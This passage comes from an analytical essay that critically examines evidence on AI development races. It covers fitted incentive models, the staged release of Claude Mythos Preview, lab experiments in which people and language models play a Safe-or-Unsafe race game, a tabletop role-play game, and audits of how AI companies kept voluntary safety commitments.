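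A month of delay gives safety research more time and so lowers the total danger. Gan calls this reduction the value of a month. It rises with the research share in the main case, and each lab raises its share until

value of a month = *N·r* + κ·(*N* − 1)·π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ is the strength of the contest, which determines how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. The discount rate appears *N* times because each lab counts only one *N*th of the danger its own speed creates.

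With three labs, *r* = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the right side is 0.75% + κ. At a research share of 50%, the value of a month is about 8.3%, so κ must be about 7.5%, the value Gan used. With this κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Nobody measured the 50%, but the same procedure works for other shares. If the labs spent 25% of their computing power on research, κ would be about 6.1%, and a one-year head start would multiply the odds by 2.1. If they spent 75%, κ would be about 8.2%, and the head start would multiply the odds by 2.7. Changing the multiplier from 2.1 to 2.7 therefore raises the research share in this model from a quarter to three quarters, and nobody knows the AI industry well enough to tell which multiplier is right.

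In Gan's main case, racing labs stop speeding up at one value of a month and a common rule would stop at another, and the contest accounts for about 94% of the gap between the two values. But the assumed research share largely determines that percentage, and Gan writes that varying the prize while refitting κ to the same target "cannot test it".

The 69 months are an output of the model. They don't depend on κ, because a common rule removes the contest, but they do depend on how fast safety research reduces the danger. Gan fitted that rate to another judgment from the same worked example, that a strict safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The resulting rule is close to a ban, since it lets each lab spend only 0.06% of its computing power on capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best result would be 30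 months, with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

If the danger is as great as Gan assumes and labs still spend half their computing power on research, impatience and indifference to the danger they create for others cannot fully explain that choice. Together they contribute 0.75%, but the model requires 8.3%.

The value of a month at a 50% share falls to 1.7% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%, and to 0.63% if it is 10%. At 10%, labs would use more than half their computing power for research even if arriving first won them nothing. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so Gan reasonably expects the right figure for the model to be higher. But a lab whose managers believed the chance was 10% would race even without a prize for speed, and an outsider could not tell it from a lab that feared the danger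 but raced for the prize.

### Where no fit exists

If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a research share of 50% an equilibrium. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems at each stage. In a short takeoff, the same 75% chance of catastrophe is spread over fewer months, so each month of exposure matters more. In a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16% and falls after that. A lab whose rivals spend 50% would then do better by almost stopping or by racing as fast as it can than by matching them.

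Given Gan's other assumptions, the model therefore rules out three labs each settling on 50% during a nine-month takeoff. A takeoff that short is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months. The labs in the model still race if Gan leaves κ at 7.5% and shortens the takeoff to nine or twelve months. They then spend 95% on research, the most that the fixed safety share allows.

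### What someone would have to measure

The obvious missing data are how much of its computing power each lab actually devotes to capability research, safety research and customers. Outsiders would need these figures, preferably every quarter and confirmed by an auditor.

That alone would only replace an assumed target with a measured one, and Gan could refit κ to it. A test also needs an estimate of κ and π from another source. Past releases might provide one, if they show how many customers and how much revenue a company gained by being a few months ahead. The labs' own estimates of the danger matter too. An analyst could then predict the research share and compare it with the real one. This test would be very hard to pass because small errors in κ change the predicted share so much, and predictions about changes look more promising.

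With κ fixed at 7.5%, Gan's model predicts that each lab spends 11% on research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four or five, which leaves nothing for customers. At least five well-known frontier developers exist, and all of them serve customers. The model therefore already looks wrong, though a defender could reply that the takeoff period hasn't begun, or that only three of the five are really at the frontier. Gan also leaves revenue earned along the way out of the labs' payoff. The prediction that research shares rise with the number of labs depends on Gan's assumption that adding labs does not change the total danger at a given research share. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as labs join.

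The best test may come when one lab slows down alone. Gan calculates that if one of the three labs cuts its research share from 50% to 5%, the other two will cut theirs to 44%. If it cuts its share almost to zero, they will go down to 35%. These predictions are unusually specific, and they contradict the common fear that rivals would speed up. They could be checked against data on computing power from before and after such a slowdown. Gan's forecast that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the labs relies on the same fitted race model and used no such data.

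### A head start for defenders

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, start from a decision that a company really faced. A new AI model is good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. The lab can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give defenders a head start of *W* weeks. Its payoff from a head start is

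defenders' welfare − *c·W*

where *c* is what each week of waiting costs the lab. Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers do, because they must test a repair and then wait for users to install it. A better model for everyone therefore speeds up both sides without helping defenders much. As the model that both sides share improves from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, defenders' welfare barely moves, from −13.8 to −13.2, and attacks become more frequent. If only the defenders have the new model for a while, they can repair more before the attackers catch up.

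In Landolt and colleagues' model, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. They compare this with Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview. Their paper came out in July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced the program. The model's result matches Anthropic's decision to let defenders go first, but the modellers' choices made this match likely.

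Nobody outside Anthropic knows what a week of waiting costs the company. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values for this cost, *c*, in a simplified example, found the values for which a head start of limited length is best, and chose 0.05 from among them. For Mythos Preview, some head start remained best at every cost they examined, which counts in favour of the incentive model. But the best length varied with the cost, and none of the costs came from a company's accounts.

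The other half of the payoff is unusual for a model of a company, because it counts the welfare of everyone who defends software at full weight and includes no profit apart from the cost of waiting. The 24-week head start raises that welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release and costs the lab 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. A lab that cared about defenders only a third as much would value the gain at 1.16, which is less than the cost. It would rather release at once than wait 24 weeks, though it might still prefer a shorter head start to none. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab weighing its private costs may choose a shorter window than is best for society. If Glasswing supports their model, it supports the idea of a public-spirited lab, but it is little evidence of what a self-interested lab would do.

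The 168-day head start also depends on some rough inputs. Five simulated security experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, read benchmark results and estimated how likely each side is to complete a step in a given week. This is a sensible stopgap when nobody has measured the rates, but the estimates are still a language model's guesses. The calculation also assumes two flaws to repair. With only one, the best head start halves to 84 days.

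### How long Anthropic restricted access

Anthropic announced the program on April 7. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software access to Mythos Preview, which many partners had already used for several weeks. The company did not plan to make the model generally available, but it hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards against misuse. On June 2, it added about 150 organizations to the program.

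A week later, 63 days after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Requests about cybersecurity go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, only to users who already had Mythos Preview.

The US government then interrupted both releases on June 12 by imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that in late June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until July 1. The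 interruption provides little evidence about Anthropic's incentives because the company didn't choose it, though Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

On October 6, 182 days after the April announcement, Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its most capable models for security professionals who pass its checks. The public still could not use the models' full hacking abilities.

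The restriction therefore lasted either 63 days or more than 182, depending on whether one counts access to the general model or to its hacking abilities. The 63 days are far short of the predicted 168, but they equal the lower end of the 9 to 15 weeks that Landolt and colleagues report for the version with one flaw. An analyst who picked the version and the end date afterwards could claim a match. The longer period is closer to what the incentive model describes, since the head start in that model ends only when attackers get the new capability. But Anthropic released an AI system with one ability blocked, an option the lab in the incentive model does not have.

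Other explanations also predict a small first release and a wider one later. Anthropic may have been short of computing power. It warned in June that demand for Fable 5 would be hard to predict, and it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough capacity. A company short of capacity loses little by serving only a few partners, and it can charge them more. After free credits worth up to $100 million, Mythos Preview was to cost partners two and a half times as much as Fable 5.

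The date of the general release also has more than one possible explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes an Anthropic manager who attributed it to greater confidence in the safeguards, and notes that the company had filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its June 2 announcement, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access. A week later, the company called its safeguards robust enough. The engineers may have finished the safeguards during that week, or the earlier statement may have been overly cautious, but the sequence still casts some doubt on the view that safeguards alone determined the date.

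### Three releases that do not fit

Landolt and colleagues also applied their model to three earlier steps between AI models. For each step, they drew 150 sets of capability numbers from the range of the simulated experts' estimates and found the best policy for each set, assuming one flaw.

| New model (compared with) | Draws in which a head start was best | Median head start | What the developer did |
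|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | General release, April 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | General release, November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | General release, February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Claude Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | Selected organizations only, April 2026 |

OpenAI put o4-mini into ChatGPT and its service for developers on the day it announced the model. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to ordinary customers in the same way, and notes that Opus 4.6 has no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests. The incentive model therefore predicts the lab's choice correctly in one of four cases, whereas a rule that labs always release to everyone at once would have been right in three.

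The model favours a head start for defenders most consistently for Mythos Preview, the only case in which a lab gave one. But the share of draws that favour a head start measures how certain the recommendation is when the inputs are uncertain, and the estimated benefit is larger for o4-mini. The average gain in defenders' welfare is 4.06 for o4-mini and 2.17 for Mythos Preview, and the recommended head start for o4-mini is twice as long. Someone using the model in 2025 would have expected OpenAI to withhold o4-mini from the public for about half a year.

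One problem is that the model has only one lab. It treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's products as a single sequence of releases, although an attacker without access to Opus 4.5 could have used a rival's latest model instead. A head start is worth much less when a competitor is about to release something similar. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work.

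The weekly cost of waiting, *c*, may have been set too low at 0.05. Dividing each average gain by the median head start gives a rough estimate of the weekly cost above which the head starts in the table would no longer be worthwhile. This is about 0.16 or less for the three earlier models and about 0.18 for Mythos Preview. A cost of 0.17 might therefore reproduce all four decisions, but shorter head starts could still be worthwhile at that cost, so someone would have to rerun the model to check. Even if 0.17 worked, it would only be calibrated to four known decisions, and the test would be whether it also predicts the next release.

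## Experiments with human players and language models

Gan had to guess how much a month's head start is worth to a lab, and Landolt and colleagues had to guess how much a lab loses by waiting a week. In an experiment, the researcher sets the prize and the danger instead of guessing them, then records what people choose. Experiments can therefore test whether people in a race respond to the prize, the danger and their rivals as the incentive models assume, with the drawback that the participants don't run AI companies.

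### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each of them to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". Han also led the work on one of the formal models of such races. In each round, each player chooses either Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them forward one and a half. Each player earns 1 unit for the round if both choose Safe and 2 units if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earns a player 1.4 units (just under three pence) more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival does.

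The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize. Winners then face a lottery in which they may suffer a "setback" and lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers keep their small earnings from each round and face no lottery.

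Suppose the maximum risk is 60%, the race ends after five rounds, and a player has chosen Unsafe three times against a rival who always chose Safe. The player wins by 6.5 steps to 5 and holds 109.2 units, but has a 3/5 × 60% = 36% chance of losing them all, which leaves about 70 units on average. Choosing Unsafe once would also have won the race, with a 12% risk and an average of about 94 units. If both players had always chosen Safe, they would have tied and earned 55 units each.

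Each player is thus tempted to be slightly less careful than the rival, but when the maximum risk is high, both can expect to earn less if they give in completely. Over a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 27 each if the maximum risk is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. In the 10% group they can expect 61 each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

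### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before they collected data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, with a stronger effect when the maximum was 90%. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round onward.

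The results supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. Their choices in the gambling task did not significantly predict their choices in the race.

The first result matters because most of the formal models predict more caution when the danger is greater. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cuts the expected payoff of two reckless players by three quarters, yet the players, who had all passed a test on the rules, behaved much the same. A sample of this size could have missed a small difference, but the models cited about AI races usually predict a larger one.

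Fernández Domingos and Han then revised their model, which now predicted a clearer difference at lower levels of risk, and recruited a third group with a maximum risk of 10%. Green and Shapiro wanted researchers to work in this order, revising a theory and then testing it on new data. The new group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, and simple comparisons with the 60% and 90% groups give p-values of 0.027 and 0.016.

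Those comparisons treat the two players in a pair as independent, though they were reacting to each other. The groups also played at different times and differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In the regressions, which account for both pairing and nationality, the 10% group does not differ significantly from the other two, even in the version that leaves out everything that happened earlier in the race. The experiment therefore offers only weak evidence that people race less when racing becomes more dangerous.

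### Following a rival, and falling behind

The data supported neither hypothesis, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the two fullest versions of the regression, the coefficients for a rival's Unsafe choice are 0.640 (p = 0.001) and 0.607 (p = 0.002). This means the odds of choosing Unsafe are a little less than twice as high after a rival's Unsafe choice. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time.

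The finding in the paper's title has much weaker support. The coefficient for each step by which a player is ahead is −0.238 (p = 0.113), or −0.296 (p = 0.048) if the regression also includes the player's first-round choice. A negative coefficient means that players take fewer risks when ahead and more when behind. But these figures apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the second regression implies a coefficient of about +0.17, so a bigger lead goes with slightly more risk-taking.

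The evidence for both patterns is weaker in a different type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. The p-value is 0.057 for the rival's last choice and 0.064 for position. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this type of regression for their question about risk preferences.

A p-value of 0.048 means that a result at least this strong would appear about one time in twenty if there were no real effect. That holds only if the researchers chose this one analysis in advance. If they examine many patterns and run several regressions, some p-value will often fall below 0.05 by chance. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their findings are exploratory and do not show what caused what. The tendency to follow a rival still deserves some weight, because it is fairly large and people do the same in many experiments with repeated games. The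 effect of falling behind deserves little weight until somebody predicts it and then finds it among new players.

The rules of this game might also explain why players who are behind take more risks. Only winners face the lottery, so a player who expects to lose also expects to avoid it, and can collect an extra 1.4 units every round by choosing Unsafe. A real developer in third place could still be harmed by its own accidents.

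Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that having one makes people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among its limitations, though they suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure. To test whether a rival makes people less careful, they would need a second group that runs the same race alone against the clock. They could also have a computer play the rival and choose Unsafe at random moments, which would show whether people really copy it.

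### What patent races found

Economists had already run laboratory races for years, mostly about patents. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a well-known model in which two firms invest in stages until one of them gets the patent. The model predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower and that the race will come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widens. Neither happened in the experiment, though leaders may have invested more than followers who were very far behind. Players who were level invested more near the finish, as predicted, but investment rose with progress in general, so the theory's explanation may be wrong. In the 2001 working-paper version, Zizzo wrote that the results gave "only limited support to the theory".

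Other patent-race theories have matched players' behavior better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran races in which each firm could also learn from its rival's research. Players invested most when they were level, less when they were ahead, and least when they were behind, roughly as the theory predicted. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment in which players could choose to cooperate. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate at first, but they stopped as they neared the finish. This fits Han and colleagues' argument that a race becomes more dangerous when the prize is near.

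Followers in Kassab and Xie's patent race invested less, whereas laggards in the AI race took more risks, if that result is real. The incentives to catch up differ between the two games. In the patent race, catching up costs money, and a firm two steps behind should stop investing altogether. In the AI race, the faster option earns more immediately, and only the winner bears its risk.

Being behind was the only condition on which the formal models compared earlier did not conflict. They all predicted that the laggard would race harder. The patent experiments suggest that this depends on how much catching up costs. A developer that has fallen behind might cut its safety testing to save money but hesitate to spend another ten billion dollars on chips. An analyst who predicts that it will "race harder" should specify whether that means cutting testing or spending more.

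### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports on language models playing the AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. In each round, a model receives the rules, the state of the race and the previous choices, and answers Safe or Unsafe. An ordinary program then calculates the result. The main comparison sets 60 records of play from each of seven models against records from 340 of the human players.

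Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

Separating the choices by maximum risk makes the differences clearer. The next table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models whose rates Pham and colleagues list at each risk level. The first row gives the prediction from a simple theory of the game. The figures for people exclude the first round.

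| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, if players strongly favour what earns more | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

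The theory in the first row comes from Fernández Domingos and Han, who built it after seeing how people played. It has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. As in Han's earlier model, players tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more, and the strength of this tendency is adjustable. When the tendency is strong, the theory predicts a collapse in Unsafe choices between 60% and 90%, which did not happen.

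To get close to the human results, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the tendency to copy higher earners very weak. At their best-fitting value, a player who compares strategies with someone earning 30 units more has a 57% chance of switching, compared with 50% if both earn the same. With so much randomness, the theory predicts middling rates at every level of risk, so matching the middling human rates is only weak evidence for its account of strategy.

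Some of the language models responded to danger more than people did. All three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the maximum risk rose. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, chose Unsafe on essentially every decision at low risk and almost never at high risk. Two identical players earn more by always choosing Unsafe at 10% risk and always choosing Safe at 90% than by doing the reverse, but Claude's choices don't show that it worked this out.

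GPT-5.4-nano comes within about six points of the human rate at every level, but its choices follow a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on each group to predict the next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in the predictions for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to the human figure, at 51%, although it chose Unsafe less than half as often as people did. A similar average is therefore poor evidence that a language model plays the game the way people do.

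People also varied much more than the language models did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the records into eleven common patterns of play, and the human players used every one. GPT-5-nano's records fell almost entirely into three patterns, and Claude Opus 5's into two.

Human choices were hard to predict as well. The statistical model for people scored 54% on a measure where guessing would give 50%.

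### Whether a language model can play a company

Pham and colleagues say that their language-model agents are not replacements for human participants, and that the game leaves out much of what surrounds a real lab. They do not claim that the agents can stand in for AI developers. If the agents could, researchers could run thousands of races between an imitation OpenAI and an imitation Anthropic, changing one condition at a time.

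Caution is needed partly because a language model can give valid answers without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changes the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. The seven include much stronger models and may well do better, but the study does not report this test for them.

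The wording of the game also matters. Qwen never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the story was about a technology race, but it did so up to about a third of the time with other stories that had the same rules. In the same trial, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The choice of story then affected play when P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. Qwen had done badly on comprehension tests for this version too, so these results mainly show how easily its answers change.

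The instructions about character had the largest effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive with one of six levels of appetite for risk. Changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

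Anyone using a language model to represent Meta would have to describe the company to it, including how cautious its managers are. That description could determine the result almost completely. It would serve the same purpose as the auxiliary assumptions that rescue incentive models after a failure, but readers would be less likely to notice it because it would be in a prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. Pham and colleagues also tested races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the prompt's length, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret.

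Researchers could still use language models to prepare an experiment with people, for example to find ambiguous rules before paying for 400 participants.

### Experts who play companies

Players in role-play exercises often know a good deal about AI. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams compete to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, and it can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes and usually rolls dice at the end to decide whether the final AI system is safe.

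*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. In at least ten of them, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. AI companies hosted four, and think tanks, universities and insurers hosted others. The breakdown of hosts has no category for governments.

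Much as a cynic would expect, the company teams spent a lot of time convincing governments that safety was important, then put off their own safety work until near the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, at least one well-resourced team usually broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying its final system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about the dangers of AI, so ignorance doesn't explain this behavior well.

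But the designers built some of this behaviour into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed it so that "companies will race ahead" unless governments act early. Teams also have conditions for victory, and they often complete their final systems on the last turn. A company that delays its release at that point has no future customers to win or reputation to protect, as a real company would.

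Another weakness is how the evidence was gathered. Three people who helped design the game also ran it, recalled what had happened, and wrote the paper with a fourth colleague, who led the discussion. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these biases, which affect some of their claims less than others. The three facilitators would probably remember if a team had ever refused to deploy, but their claims that something "usually" happened are less reliable because nobody kept count.

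A deeper problem with using the game as evidence about companies is that someone who plays Microsoft does what they think Microsoft would do. The results therefore show what people interested in AI believe about AI companies, and those people may have formed their beliefs partly from the arguments the game is supposed to test. A match between the game's results and an incentive model may only mean that the players had heard of the model.

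The designers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. For example, they could let the game continue for several turns after the first deployment, with customers and courts reacting to accidents. If teams then began to delay deployment, ending the game at the first deployment would look like the main cause of the recklessness. Independent observers could record each team's choices during play.

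### From players to companies

The most obvious difference between these players and a real developer is the amount of money at stake. People in the AI race experiment received £2 for taking part and could earn at most another £5. Larger stakes might make them calculate more carefully or make the prize harder to resist, so it isn't clear which way the small sums bias the result.

A more important limitation is that a setback in the experiment takes money only from the winner who took the risk. In most of the formal models, one developer's disaster also ruins its rivals, and a disaster at a real company could hurt people who never had a say. The experiment therefore can't test the argument that a firm may as well race because it would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. It also can't show whether someone willing to gamble with two pounds would gamble with other people's lives.

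Players also know things that developers do not. Their screens show the risk of a setback in every round, while people in the AI industry disagree widely about how dangerous their work is. Players see whether their rival just chose Safe or Unsafe, but a developer that sees a competitor release a model rarely knows how much testing the competitor skipped. If the tendency to follow a rival carries over to companies at all, it should appear first in the timing of releases, which everyone can observe.

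Players also have no board, investors, regulators or worried employees who might object to their decisions, which they make within two minutes against an anonymous rival. In a company, some of these people would slow things down and others would speed them up. For example, investors who want a return may press for an early release, while lawyers ask for more tests. An experiment with teams, in which one member is accountable for profit and another for accidents, would be slightly more realistic.

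The experiments can test whether people respond to the incentives of a race as the models assume. In the best experiment so far, players seemed to respond to what a rival did and hardly at all to how large the danger was. But the experimenters chose the incentives, making careless players 50% faster and giving the winner 100 units and the loser nothing. If skipping safety tests saves a lab only a few days, or if coming second is nearly as profitable as coming first, the same people could have little reason to race if they ran an AI company.

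## How developers kept and revised their safety commitments

Outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside an AI company, but they can read its promises and check some of them. Since 2023, developers have publicly committed to testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and, in a few cases, stopping development if safety work fell behind. Companies face no penalty for breaking most of these promises.

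The incentive models suggest that a self-interested company will keep a safety commitment when doing so costs little or helps sales, and will loosen an expensive one under pressure from competitors. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads a nonprofit that grades AI companies, said in an interview carried by Magzter that unregulated companies are in a "race to the bottom".

Others hope for a "race to the top". If one developer publishes its test results, for example, customers and job applicants may ask why its rivals don't, and the rivals follow. This is an incentive model too, since the rivals act out of self-interest. Under both views, cheap and visible practices should spread. The two views differ on expensive practices, which spread only if buyers, employees or lawmakers reward them enough to cover the cost.

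### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which use phrases from the White House text. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had taken the action described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

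The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did much better on some promises than on others:

| Promise | Companies that earned the point (of 16) |
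|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Have its own staff attack its models to find weaknesses | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share unpublished safety information with the government | 2 |
| Cover all the listed dangers when attacking its models | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
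| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The top rows fit the prediction about promises that are easy to keep. Reporting what a model can do is close to advertising, and all 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Sharing unpublished findings with officials is more awkward, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

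The bottom row doesn't fit the prediction. Teaching the public about AI is cheap for companies of this size and makes good publicity, yet none of them earned the point. Bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, don't fit well either. They only work if people know about them, so Wang and colleagues were surprised that eight companies scored zero on this commitment and that the average was 34%. Companies may find bounties burdensome because they invite strangers to find embarrassing faults, but this explanation relies on an extra assumption chosen after seeing the score. For a proper test, someone would have to rank all 30 promises by how burdensome they are to keep before looking at the results.

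Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training a model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17% for this commitment in their abstract and 23% in their results. The averages differ because of one company, Palantir, which has all three points in their detailed table but is listed in their text among 11 companies with none.

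The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures. Many companies got full marks because they make no models that produce either. Each of them received four points this way, as many as Apple earned in total.

### Disclosure and conduct

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies chose to publish, not leaks or press reports. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A zero for protecting model weights may therefore mean that a company's security is weak, or that it is good but the company prefers not to describe it. Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness could weaken security.

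A point can also mean less than it seems, because Wang and colleagues credited a company for a constructive step even if it did something else that undermined that step. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies could average 53% either by breaking half their promises or by keeping nearly all of them but describing only half.

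The study also does not compare what the companies did with what they would have done without the pledge. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%. Both had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the first group's extra two months explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may have scored well for a similar reason, since large companies that train their own models have more to report and more staff to report it.

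Researchers could apply the same 30 questions to documents that the signatories published before July 2023, and to companies that never signed, such as xAI. If OpenAI would have scored 70% in the month before it signed, the pledge could explain at most 13 of its 83 percentage points. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed. Such reports would help, though a company would have a reason to credit the pledge with changes it had already planned.

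### Later scorecards

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their data, computing power, models and users. Two members of the team had also worked on the White House study. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open, because the researchers had changed the test. Among other changes, they set a stricter standard for what counts as disclosure, according to the project's web page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about the fall for this reason.

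In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report about itself, but in 2025 the researchers themselves had to collect the information on six companies, including Anthropic. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

Some of the decline is real, though. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but did not do so in 2025.

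How developers rank depends heavily on which questions they are scored on. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, the highest in the index's history, after getting only 53% in the White House study and nothing for protecting model weights. OpenAI came first in the White House study but was in the middle group on transparency, where the average was 36.

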